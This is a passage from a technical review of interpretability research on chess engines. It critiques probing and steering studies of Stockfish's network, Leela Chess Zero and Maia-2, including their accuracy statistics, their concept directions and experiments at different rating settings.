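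| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

They conclude that accuracy is only moderately correlated with importance, and recommend using neural probes and the drop after retraining where possible. With only six concepts, though, the correlations are very uncertain. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% interval by converting the correlation r to z:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with limits z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

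and converting the limits back. With n = 6, the interval for 0.69 runs from about −0.28 to 0.96, and the one for 0.92 from about 0.43 to 0.99. The data therefore can't establish that ridge accuracy is related to importance at all. The difference between 0.69 for ridge and 0.73 for the neural probe means very little.

The choice of concepts probably also raised the correlations. Pálsson and Björnsson deliberately included some concepts that chess books treat as important, some that the books don't, and one that should not matter. Correlations tend to be higher among concepts that differ this much in importance than among concepts of similar importance.

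They also tested how well the measures predict Elo losses. They fitted a line to five of the concepts, predicted the sixth, and repeated this for each concept in turn. These are the average errors in Elo points:

| Probe | Accuracy | Drop after retraining | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 9.6 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| Decision trees | 9.8 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Neural network | 8.8 | 3.7 | 8.9 |

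Predicting each concept's loss as the average of the other five, without using a probe, gives an error of 10.2. Ridge accuracy predicts the loss hardly better than that. The drop after retraining predicts it much better, especially with the neural probe.

Part of that success may come from the experiment's design, since the Elo loss and the drop in probe accuracy are both differences between the same retrained network and the normal one. If leaving out certain positions changes a network a lot, for whatever reason, the network may well play worse and also be harder to probe. The drop in accuracy is also of limited practical use as a predictor, since anyone who has retrained the network can measure the Elo loss directly.

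Pálsson and Björnsson found the comparison with an untrained network unhelpful. Their conclusion is fair for predicting Elo, but the comparison is still useful as a control.

### Changed piece values

Training the network without positions where only one side has a queen lowered its playing strength by just 31.6 Elo points, less than half of what Stockfish gained by switching to a network. A program that had no estimate of a queen's value would play far worse. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated each network's piece values by regressing its evaluation on the differences in piece counts. Without the queen-advantage positions, the queen's value fell by only about half a pawn.

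The network must have obtained most of the queen's value some other way. It could have come from positions with two queens against one, which stayed in the training data, or from the direct path for material. If the training program initializes that path with standard piece values instead of random numbers, leaving out positions can't remove those values. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the initialization, since starting from standard values would make the Elo loss a poor measure of how much the network relies on material.

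The changes for the other pieces suggest what the Elo losses do measure:

| Positions left out | Change in piece value |
|---|---|
| Bishop pair | Second bishop too low |
| Knight pair | Second knight too high |
| Rook pair | Second rook hardly changed |
| Queen advantage | Queen about half a pawn lower |

A simple explanation is that a network trained without examples of a pair values the second piece much like the first. It would then undervalue a second bishop, because two bishops are worth more than twice one bishop. It would overvalue a second knight if two knights are worth slightly less than twice one. If so, the Elo loss for the bishop pair measures how much more the two bishops are worth together than separately, which makes it closer to Stockfish's imbalance score than to its material score.

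### When a linear probe loses track of a queen

Pálsson and Björnsson argue for neural probes partly from their earlier example, in which a linear probe could no longer detect White's queen in an autoencoder that compresses positions to 32 numbers. The autoencoder's layers have 1,024, 64, 32, 64, 1,024 and 768 outputs.

The same thing happened with a simpler concept, whether White's queen is on d1. The input represents this as a single number, so a linear probe there can read it perfectly. By the 32-number layer, part of this information was in a form that a weighted sum couldn't recover. Pálsson adds in his thesis that the decision trees also failed to follow the true trend, and relates the result to the fall in some of AlphaZero's probe scores in later layers.

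The test is less relevant to the layer that Pálsson and Björnsson probed in Stockfish. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230531-0651* (2023) records an increase in the first layer from 1,024 to 1,536, so the earlier version 15.1 probably had 1,024 sums per side. That is more than the 768 numbers needed to describe the board, so there is no need to compress it. The small layers inside the sub-networks are more like the autoencoder's narrow layer, and a linear probe would be more likely to miss something there.

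### Removing one concept without removing others

Pálsson and Björnsson caution that leaving out a concept may also remove other valuable concepts that often occur with it. When only one side has a queen, for example, the material is often very unequal or the weaker side has several pieces for the queen. A network that never trains on these positions may become worse at judging exposed kings or coordinating rooks, and the Elo loss would include the effect of those weaknesses. They checked that all stages of the game were still well represented and used the changed piece values to look for unexpected side effects, but they say the problem needs more study.

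None of the six concepts measures activity, and mobility would be much harder to leave out of the training data. One side nearly always has at least slightly more of it, so removing every position with a difference would leave almost no data. A researcher could remove only the positions with equal material and a large lead in mobility, but the network would still train on smaller leads and could extrapolate from them, much as it seems to have done with the second bishop. The Elo loss would then measure how far large leads differ from what the network could extrapolate from smaller ones, not how much it relies on mobility overall.

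## Leela Chess Zero: concept directions and the preferences of its layers

Stockfish's network outputs only an evaluation, so experiments on it can't connect material or mobility to a choice between moves. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, also has a policy head, which learns from games of self-play to match how often a search visited each move. The project publishes its networks, and two groups have used them to relate Stockfish 8's scores to individual moves.

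Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used the network T78, which they describe as similar to AlphaZero, and read the activations of layer 40, the last before the heads. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used T82-768x15x24h, a transformer with 15 layers. They have since expanded their study under the title *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

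Leela's transformer keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and any square can take in information from any other within a single layer. A rook on a1 can therefore interact with a piece on a8 in the first layer, while AlphaZero needs about four blocks. A 15-layer Leela transformer has about 109 million parameters (Cruz, 2025, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*). Because the two designs are so different, a result from one network may not hold for the other.

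### From two classes to a direction

In a 2025 conference paper, Kim and colleagues set out to generate comments on chess moves. Language models write fluently about chess but often describe pieces or threats that aren't there, so the researchers used probes to tell a language model what a move had changed.

The researchers took 200,000 positions from the Lichess database and used Stockfish 8 to compute 21 scores for each. For every score, they labelled the highest 5% of positions "positive" and the lowest 5% "negative", giving 10,000 of each, and dropped the rest. They then trained a linear support vector machine to separate the two classes using layer 40's activations.

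A support vector machine uses the same weighted sum as logistic regression but chooses the weights differently. With y = +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, the standard version minimises

½|w|² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·z + b))

where C is a constant. An example adds nothing to the sum once it is on the correct side of the boundary by a large enough margin, so the boundary depends only on examples that are close to it or on the wrong side. The weight vector w is the concept direction, and a position's concept score is its distance from the boundary:

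score = (w·z + b) / |w|

To explain a move, the system computes all the scores before and after it and ranks the concepts by how much they changed. The constant b cancels:

change = w·(z_after − z_before) / |w|

Take the earlier position in which Black's pawn moves from e7 to e6 and frees the bishop on f8. With invented scores, the calculation might be:

| Concept | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
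| Black mobility | −0.8 | 0.3 | +1.1 |
| Pawns | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Material | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Black's mobility ranks first, so the comment should mention the bishop. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) says the system uses the top five concepts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, receives these along with the position, the move, an engine's evaluation, some sample comments and a list of all attacks on the opponent's pieces.

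Distances along different directions have no common unit, which makes the ranking unreliable. If activations vary twice as much along the mobility direction as along the material direction, mobility will tend to rank higher whatever the move. Dividing each change by its standard deviation over many moves would correct this, but Kim and colleagues don't describe doing this.

The researchers also don't explain how they handled the side to move. Leela's input, like AlphaZero's, is given from the perspective of the side to move, while the labels are for White and Black. A linear probe on the raw input can't convert the material balance from one perspective to the other. Either the researchers reoriented the data, or the network has combined the material balance with the side to move by layer 40.

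### What the accuracies amount to

The probes have an average accuracy of 0.91 over the 21 scores, but testing only on extreme positions makes the task much easier. In a bell curve, the top 5% of labels are on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so even a rough estimate usually gets the class right. If a probe's predictions and the labels both follow bell curves and r² is 0.25, the probe will classify about 88% of the extreme positions correctly. The same probe would be right for only 67% of positions if it classified the full set as above or below the median.

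The last column below gives the r² that would be enough to produce each reported accuracy under the same assumption. Real labels aren't bell-shaped, so these values are rough.

| Score | Accuracy | Sufficient r² |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Imbalance | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| White mobility | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Black mobility | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| White space, Black space | 1.00 | over 0.6 |

A probe can therefore reach an accuracy of 0.93 for material and still miss most of the variation in material among ordinary positions. The imbalance probe has a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.73, so it misclassifies about a third of the low-imbalance positions. AlphaZero's probes could no longer predict imbalance after its last block. Leela's accuracy of 0.80 hardly contradicts that, since such a weak relation to imbalance would be enough to produce it.

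The near-perfect results for mobility and space may depend heavily on the stage of the game, since these labels are for one side only. The lowest 5% for mobility probably includes many opening positions, where most pieces are still blocked in, and a probe could recognise these positions by the pieces on their starting squares. For space, a probe may need only a rough count of the pieces.

Kim and colleagues don't report probes on the raw board, an untrained network or random labels, so their accuracies don't show that training made material or mobility easier to read. They take the average accuracy of 0.91 as evidence that the network identifies and uses these concepts, but they ran no intervention that could test whether it uses them.

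### Do the concepts improve the comments?

Five players with Chess.com rapid ratings above 1500 compared the system's comments with four alternatives. Each player rated 250 comments, five for each of 50 moves, in random order. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Human players wrote the forum comments, and GAC is an older neural network trained on such comments.

| Source of comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Clarity | Fluency |
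|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GAC | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with engine | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The full system's comments were about as correct as the human ones and covered more of the important points. The players agreed moderately well on correctness (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) but much less on the other ratings (0.18 to 0.24).

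Players also marked the kinds of mistakes they found:

| Kind of mistake | GPT-4o | With engine | With engine and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move or missing piece | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Tactical or immediate advantage | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Positional or long-term advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Evaluation of the move or position | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o did not make fewer positional mistakes, although one would expect it to if the mobility and space directions had given it useful information about activity. It improved in tactics and in naming pieces that exist, but the list of attacks could also have helped with both. Kim and colleagues present that list as part of their own system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. A better control would keep the rest of the prompt and replace the ranked concepts with random ones.

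They concede that Stockfish's own functions would give more accurate concept scores than the probes do. They prefer the probes because a strong network may represent things that human-made functions leave out, and because its concept scores could help trace its mistakes. The first reason is doubtful here, since they trained every direction to match a Stockfish score.

### A test on new positions

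In October 2026, Press and Golubev tested the system's explanations in a different way, by checking whether the ideas in an explanation still separate good positions from bad ones several moves later. They turned each idea into a motif, a yes/no property of a position written as a short Python function.

They started from 100 positions in master games. In each, the best move left the player ahead by 0.75 to 1.25 pawns according to Stockfish 18, and an alternative move was at least 0.75 pawns worse. From each starting position, Stockfish played out several continuations, and the researchers collected later positions without checks or immediate captures of material:

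- "Positives" follow the best move and keep its advantage.
- "Negatives" follow the weaker move.
- "Nearby negatives" follow the best move but include a later mistake that loses the advantage.

The researchers give the language model four positives and four negatives, and it generates motifs to explain the difference. They then apply the motifs to eight new positions of each kind. A motif should be true for the positives and false for the others, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies.

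For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might be true for all the positives and false for all the negatives only because the two first moves led to different pawn structures. If it's also true for all the nearby negatives, its accuracy is 100% on the positives, 100% on the negatives and 0% on the nearby negatives, and the motif scores 0.

To test the commentary system, Press and Golubev gave its top concepts and the eight sample positions to Fable 5, an Anthropic language model, which wrote the commentary. Fable 5 then translated each commentary into up to three motifs and checked in two further steps that the motifs kept its meaning. A commentary with no acceptable motif scored 0.

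They compared this with asking Fable 5 directly for motifs and with their own method, BinProp. In BinProp, a language model proposes motifs one at a time, and the program keeps those that are true more often in 100,000 positions where the player to move is ahead than in 100,000 where that player is behind. For instance, "ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the first set and 5.5% of the second. For each test case, BinProp selects three motifs that have a large gap between the two sets and fit the eight sample positions.

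| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 asked directly | 0.031 |
| Concept-guided commentary | 0.051 |
| BinProp | 0.296 |

The scoring rule makes all these numbers look worse than they are. A function that tossed a coin for each position would average about 0.35 and beat all three methods. Its errors would be spread over the three groups, while a real motif tends to give the same answer for similar positions and so often gets a whole group wrong. The scores are still useful for comparing methods that look for real properties, and BinProp's lead is large. The difference between 0.031 and 0.051 is only weak evidence that the concepts helped, because over 100 starting positions it is equivalent to two of them going from 0 to a perfect score.

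The 0.051 figure does not establish that Leela's concept directions are bad. Even with a perfectly accurate mobility probe, the explanation could fail because mobility doesn't separate the good positions from the bad ones, because Fable 5 wrote about something else, or because the Python function captured only part of what it wrote. The system also compares the positions just before and after a single move, but the test positions come at least six half-moves later. In one example, the concept-guided commentary on a knight move to e4 identified a centralised knight, but a knight can easily stay in the centre after the advantage has gone. BinProp instead combined material balance, king safety and attacking pressure.

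Press and Golubev say that the score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. They also explain the choices of Stockfish 18, while the concept directions come from Leela.

### Move probabilities from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues connected Stockfish's scores to Leela's own choice of moves without training any probes. They used the logit lens, which applies the policy head to the activations of earlier layers. To read layer ℓ, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps between them, and passed the result to the policy head. This gives a probability π_ℓ(m) for every legal move m, as if the network had stopped computing at that layer.

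For each legal move, they then use Stockfish 8 to work out how much the move changes a score c, from the perspective of the player who makes it:

Δc(m) = c(after m) − c(before m)

The layer's preference for c is the average change, weighted by the move probabilities:

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) × Δc(m)

Suppose that White has only two moves. One captures a pawn with a rook, which gains 1 point of material but costs White 3 squares of mobility. The other puts the rook on an open file, which gains 5 squares and no material. The probabilities below are invented:

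| | Probability of capture | Probability of open file | Material preference | Mobility preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 5 = −1.4 |
| Late layer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 5 = 2.6 |

The two moves have the same effects in both rows, so the change from a preference for material to one for mobility comes entirely from the difference in probabilities.

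Sandmann and colleagues did this calculation for 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, using 93 versions of Stockfish's scores. They plot the curves for material and mobility but don't give their values in the text or describe either curve separately. For most scores, they report that preferences jump about from the input to layer 5, hardly change from layer 6 to layer 10, and rise or fall smoothly from layer 11 onwards.

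They discuss only the king safety and threats scores individually. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats or expose the enemy king. Later layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Playing strength follows a similar pattern. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, layer 5's policy had an Elo rating of 1004 and layer 10's had 1084. Ratings then rose to 1361 at layer 12, 1731 at layer 13 and 2264 for the whole network. The curves for roughly the first ten layers therefore describe a very weak player, whose ranking of moves has little in common with the final ranking.

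#### Material as a count of captures

The material curve mostly measures how much probability goes to captures, weighted by the value of the captured piece. A player's own move never removes that player's own pieces, so with a plain piece count, a quiet move changes nothing and a capture or promotion always adds something. The preference for material therefore can't be negative, and even random moves give a positive value. Stockfish's material score also includes bonuses for squares, but Sandmann and colleagues found that it separated captures from other candidate moves almost perfectly.

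The formula also does not account for the opponent's reply. If a queen takes a protected pawn, the move counts as a gain of one pawn, although the opponent can take the queen next.

Sandmann and colleagues list the move probabilities at every layer for several puzzles. The table shows the total probability of all captures for two of these puzzles. In the first, the winning move is a queen capture with check. In the second, it is a rook sacrifice on g7 that wins the opponent's queen.

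| Layer | First puzzle | Second puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 7% | 14% |
| 0 | 98% | 80% |
| 6 | 92% | 95% |
| 10 | 94% | 98% |
| 12 | 94% | 89% |
| 13 | 48% | 53% |
| Final | 7% | 32% |

In both puzzles, captures get most of the probability from the first layer almost to the last, and then lose much of it within two layers. These examples aren't typical, because both are "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer ranks the solution first but the final output doesn't. The solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Puzzles selected this way should therefore show a late fall in the probability of captures, and the fall may be much smaller in ordinary positions.

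#### Preference without representation

A layer can have a strong preference for gaining material without representing the material balance. Capturing a pawn changes the balance by one point whether the player was a queen ahead or a queen behind, so the formula doesn't depend on the balance before the move. To favour captures, a layer only needs to detect that one piece attacks another. The piece values in the calculation come from Stockfish, not from the network.

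A layer can also encode material balance without showing a preference for material. If a probe could recover the exact material balance from a layer, but the policy head gave every legal move the same probability, the layer's preference for material would be no greater than a random player's. The policy head was trained only on the last layer's output, so it may also be unable to use information that an earlier layer encodes in a different form.

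Material also affects the mobility curve. Capturing a rook removes all of its moves, which improves the capturing side's mobility relative to the opponent's, so a layer that only favours captures would also appear to favour mobility. One could check this by excluding captures, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and recomputing the mobility preference. Subtracting the value for a player who chooses among the remaining moves at random would show how much of the preference comes from the layer's ranking of those moves.

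Sandmann and colleagues caution against comparing the heights of different curves. Many scores don't change in positions that lack the relevant pieces, and these zero changes lower the averages by different amounts. A higher curve for material than for mobility therefore doesn't show a stronger preference for material. Changes in one curve from layer to layer are more informative.

The preferences also describe the policy head, which doesn't always agree with the value head. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value head favours the position after the solution, even though the policy head ranks another move first. A fall in the material preference in late layers would therefore not show that Leela's evaluation gives material less weight.

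#### Changing the activations

For each score and layer, Sandmann and colleagues computed the direction in activation space that most increases the final preference for that score, averaged over 10,000 positions. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations on every square and counted how many of 10,000 puzzles the network solved.

The largest effect came from making the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. At layer 13, this change raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a set not used to choose its strength. With one fixed strength, the network solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. Directions for material, mobility and the other scores besides king safety and threats had smaller and less consistent effects, though some did better than random directions.

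Leela's choice of move responds to the changes in these experiments, but this doesn't show that the network represents the scores along those directions. Sandmann and colleagues chose each direction for its effect on the move probabilities, so a direction that increases the preference for material could work just by making captures more likely.

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, derived their directions from labels but didn't test how those directions affect Leela's play. A researcher could combine the two methods on a single network by fitting a mobility probe to one layer, adding its direction to the activations, and measuring whether the final policy shifts towards quiet moves that increase mobility. If it did, and random directions of the same size had no such effect, that would be evidence that the policy depends on what the probe measures.

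## Maia-2: the same concepts at different playing strengths

Maia-2, a network from the University of Toronto, learns to predict the move that a person with a given rating would play, including mistakes, whereas AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero learn to win. The rating is an input, so a researcher can run the same position through the same weights at a beginner's rating and at an expert's, then compare the activations. In one mate-in-one puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the mating move rises from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900.

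Two studies with overlapping authors probe Maia-2 at different rating settings. They examine whether it plays worse at low ratings because chess concepts are harder to read from its activations or because those concepts have less influence on its moves. Neither study includes a label for material balance or mobility, so the results provide only indirect evidence about them, through related concepts.

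### Where the rating enters

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained Maia-2, a network with 23.3 million parameters, on 169 million Lichess games. Its input has 12 grids for the pieces and six for the side to move, castling rights and en passant captures. When Black is to move, they mirror the position so that the network always plays from White's side. Twelve residual blocks like AlphaZero's turn the input into eight 8×8 maps. The network converts each map into a token, a list of 1,024 numbers, and two transformer blocks then pass information between the eight tokens.

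Inside a transformer block, each token has a query, which determines how much information it takes from each of the other tokens. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns 128 numbers for each category. It adds these to the queries after a linear transformation W:

query = query from the position + W × (player's rating numbers, opponent's rating numbers)

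Maia-2 uses the rating only in the transformer blocks, so everything before them is identical at every setting. The policy head has no rating input, so if the predicted move changes with the setting, the activations that reach the policy head must have changed. The predicted move changes in up to 22% of positions when the player's own rating is changed, and in up to 6% when the opponent's is.

Maia-2 also has an auxiliary head, which learns to mark every legal move and to predict which piece the person moved, which piece was captured and whether the move gave check. This would make the results of a mobility probe harder to interpret. The number of legal moves is close to a plain mobility count for the side to move, and training rewards the network for making legal moves easy to read from its final activations. A good mobility score from those activations would be much less surprising than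 in AlphaZero, whose training had no such target.

### Graded scores and simple facts

Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 just before and just after its transformer blocks, using 500,000 random positions from Lichess games. For numerical labels they fitted L1-penalised regressions, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. For yes/no labels they used logistic regression and scored it with macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the scores for "yes" and "no", so a probe can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

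The main text of the article discusses four labels:

- Stockfish's total evaluation in the middlegame
- Stockfish's middlegame bonuses and penalties for White's pieces
- whether the player to move has two bishops
- whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen

An appendix adds four more: the endgame versions of the two Stockfish scores, whether the opponent has two bishops, and whether the player to move can capture on d3.

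After the transformer blocks, the scores for both middlegame labels rise with the rating setting, while the scores for the two yes/no labels in the main text barely change. Tang and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, so only the trends are available. Before the transformer blocks, none of the scores change with the rating, because it hasn't entered the computation yet.

They also report lower scores for the Stockfish labels after the transformer blocks than before, and suggest that the network may be adjusting for the imperfections of human players.

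The label for White's pieces probably does not measure material, even though the article also describes it as "aggregate piece values". Stockfish's middlegame function, as reproduced on a University of Vermont page, adds up piece values, imbalance, "pieces" and mobility as separate terms. The "pieces" term covers things like rooks on open files and trapped rooks, so this label is probably the closest thing to activity in the 2024 study. Like other one-sided scores, however, it partly reflects how many pieces are left.

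The total evaluation includes material and mobility, but a rise in its score could come from either one or from neither. The rise may also reflect human results more than how well the network represents the position. The final activations feed the value head, which predicts the result of a game between two people with the stated ratings. Suppose that a one-pawn lead gives an expected score of 53% between beginners and 62% between strong players (invented numbers). The value head has the same weights at every rating setting, so the activations have to change more for the same pawn when the ratings are high. Stockfish's evaluation would then account for more of the variation in the activations and could be easier to read from them.

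### The 172 yes/no concepts

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, took the second kind of label much further. They wrote 172 yes/no tests that a program can compute from the current board without any search. Grouped by their relation to material and activity, the tests are:

| Concept | Number | Relation to material or activity |
|---|---|---|
| More attackers than defenders on a given square | 128 | Material that a side may soon win |
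| Capture possible on one of eight squares | 16 | A single available move |
| Pinned piece | 10 | Activity of the pinned piece |
| Fork | 7 | Material that a side may soon win |
| Connected rooks, control of an open file | 4 | Activity of rooks and queens |
| Contested open file | 1 | Activity, without saying whose |
| Bishop pair | 2 | A combination of pieces, as in imbalance |
| Queen can be captured | 2 | Material that a side may soon win |
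| King in danger | 2 | Activity near the enemy king |

No test measures which side has more material or how many squares the pieces can reach. In the 128 tests that Jiao and colleagues call "square control", the answer is "yes" only if a piece stands on the square and its attackers outnumber its defenders. Despite the name, this differs from mobility because empty squares never count, and they make up most of the squares a piece can move to.

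The tests also don't account for piece values. If a pawn attacks a knight that another pawn defends, there is one attacker and one defender, so the answer is "no", even though the capture wins a knight for a pawn.

For each concept, they collected up to 5,000 "yes" positions and an equal number of "no" positions. They used 70% for training, 10% for choosing the L1 penalty and 20% for testing. They averaged the activations over the eight tokens, which leaves 1,024 numbers per position, and fitted a separate probe after each transformer block at each of the 11 settings. In every setting, both players had the same rating.

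Averaged over all concepts and settings, the probes were right in 96.0% of test positions after the first block and 95.9% after the second. The standard deviation across the 11 settings was 0.57 percentage points for a typical concept, or about 11 positions in a test set of 2,000. The probes therefore work about as well on Maia-2's activations when it plays like a beginner as when it plays like an expert.

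Separate probes could in principle reach the same accuracy by reading each setting in a different way. Jiao and colleagues therefore took the probes from one setting and applied them, unchanged, to the activations from another:

| Probe fitted at | Tested at | After block 1 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each setting | The same setting | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Each setting | All other settings | 95.6% | 95.4% |
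| Highest | Lowest | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Lowest | Highest | 94.7% | 94.3% |

Most of what a probe learns at one setting works at the others. The worst drop in accuracy, from 96.0% to 93.2%, still matters a little because it means about 70% more errors.

#### What 96% could consist of

Jiao and colleagues report no probes on the raw board, an untrained network or random labels, and for most of their concepts a probe on the raw board could score well. One of their concepts is whether e5 holds an enemy piece with more attackers than defenders. Every "yes" position has an enemy piece on e5. If only 12% of the "no" positions have one (an invented figure), a probe that predicts "yes" whenever an enemy piece is on e5 will be right in all of the "yes" positions and 88% of the "no" positions, for an accuracy of 94%, without any information about attackers or defenders.

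The input grids contain each piece's location, so there is little reason to expect a probe to read it better at one rating than another. The probe's accuracy could therefore stay at 96% largely because it can read piece locations at every setting, even if the information about attackers and defenders changes more. Using only "no" positions with an enemy piece on the square would remove this shortcut. The shortcut would matter less for pins and open files, and Jiao and colleagues report flat accuracy across settings for those groups too.

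Probe accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly the activations respond to a concept. Suppose a threat moves the activations along the concept direction by 1 unit at the lowest setting and 3 units at the highest, and other differences between positions add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. A probe fitted at either setting would classify more than 99% of positions correctly. But the policy head, whose weights are fixed, would receive a signal three times as large from the threat at the highest setting. Measuring the average distance between "yes" and "no" positions along one fixed direction at all 11 settings would show whether this happens.

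#### Do the two studies conflict?

Tang and colleagues (2024) found that some scores rise with the rating, while Jiao and colleagues found that accuracy stays level. This is probably because they used different labels. The scores that rose were for Stockfish's graded evaluations, which are not among Jiao and colleagues' 172 tests. Both studies include the bishop pair, queen captures and captures on d3. For the bishop pair and queen captures, Tang and colleagues also report that the rating has little effect.

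The methods also differ, since the 2024 probes could read all eight tokens separately and the 2026 probes read only their average. The code page for CSSLab's *Maia-2* describes the 172-concept probes as an extension of the earlier analysis, not an exact reproduction.

It is still unknown whether skill level affects how readable material balance and mobility are. A piece count is a simple fact like the bishop pair, so it should be about equally readable at every setting. Mobility is also a fact about the current board, but it takes a range of values like Stockfish's total, so its readability may vary with skill. Probing for both at the same 11 settings would settle this, and the network is small and public.

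Without training a probe, a researcher could also test Maia-2 by repeating the AlphaZero regression at each rating setting, predicting the value head's output from material and mobility, to see which weight grows faster as the rating rises. This would show how each quantity relates to results at different levels of human play, but it still wouldn't show whether the network uses either quantity.

### Positions with a skill gap

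If the measured concepts are equally readable at every setting, something else must explain the bad moves. Jiao and colleagues propose that the rating changes how much the concepts influence the choice of move. To test this, they needed positions where the predicted move clearly changes with the rating.

Lichess games contained 2.28 million positions where Maia-2 chooses a worse move at low strength settings and then, from some setting upwards, always chooses the engine's best move. The final set keeps the 1,147,280 positions where the move at the lowest setting reduces the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. For a player who could have kept the position level, a 10-point drop is a loss of about 1.1 pawns on the engine's scale.

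The later tests also required positions where a given concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the move at the lowest strength setting did not. A move deals with a threatened piece, for example, by moving or defending it. Seventy-one concepts had at least 500 such positions.

This selection guarantees that Maia-2 is wrong in every position at the lowest setting and right in every position at the highest. These figures therefore don't measure how often it blunders in ordinary games, and any disturbance at the lowest setting can only leave its accuracy at zero or raise it.

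### Retraining the output layer

Maia-2's policy head is one linear layer that scores each move from the final 1,024 activations and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. Jiao and colleagues retrained only this layer, separately for each of the 71 concepts, to choose the best move at all 11 settings. The table shows how often the network then chose the best move in new positions, and the results of a second experiment that amplified features inside the network.

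| Rating setting | Original | Random features amplified | Selected features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining nearly closes the gap between the settings. At the settings where the original network had chosen the wrong move, blunders fell from 52.5% of moves to 8.0%. The lowest band covers two settings, below 1100 and 1100–1199. The original accuracy at the below-1100 setting is zero because of how the positions were selected. If the two settings count equally, the original accuracy at 1100–1199 was about 29%.

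Jiao and colleagues conclude that retraining mainly improves accuracy at the low settings, without reducing it at the high ones. The table supports this up to 1999. But the positions were selected so that the original network is right in all of them at 2000 and above, so retraining can only lower accuracy there. The 91.2% accuracy in the band just below suggests that it probably does.

A layer trained only on activations from the highest setting did almost as well, reaching 80.0% in the lowest band. The best move must therefore be readable in much the same way at the lowest and highest settings.

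#### Why recovery is not the original mechanism

A retrained policy head is in effect a linear probe with the best move as its label. Retraining the head leaves the activations unchanged, so high accuracy shows that the best move is linearly decodable from them, but not that Maia-2 uses that information when it chooses a move. Pálsson and Björnsson came closer to addressing that question with Stockfish, because they left a concept out of the training data and so changed what the network had learned.

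The rating enters Maia-2 through the queries in the transformer blocks, and the original policy head has the same weights at every rating. Jiao and colleagues say that successfully changing the output layer doesn't imply that Maia-2 adapts to skill in that layer. The blunders must come from differences in the activations, and a new output layer can compensate for those differences without revealing what they are.

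The choice of positions may also have made the task easier than it looks. For example, in all the training positions for the concept "enemy piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders", the best move deals with that piece, normally by capturing it. The layer trained on this concept can therefore learn to prefer captures on e5 in general. If the piece is undefended and only one piece attacks it, there is only one such capture, and the layer will find it without using anything else about the position.

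Jiao and colleagues also checked whether retraining had simply produced a better player. They tested each retrained layer on the positions for the other concepts, where it did worse on average than the original network in every band except the lowest. They take this as evidence that each layer brings out information about its own concept. But a layer that had learned to prefer captures on e5 would also do worse on the other concepts. A useful control would be to retrain only the constants that the layer adds to the moves' scores. These constants are the same in every position, so any improvement from retraining them would not come from the activations.

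### Amplifying features

The second experiment does change the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations with a few features from a large set, then rebuilds the activations from those features. Jiao and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features on part of the second transformer block's output. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well they separated "yes" from "no" positions. They multiplied the top features by a factor, rebuilt the activations and let Maia-2 choose a move.

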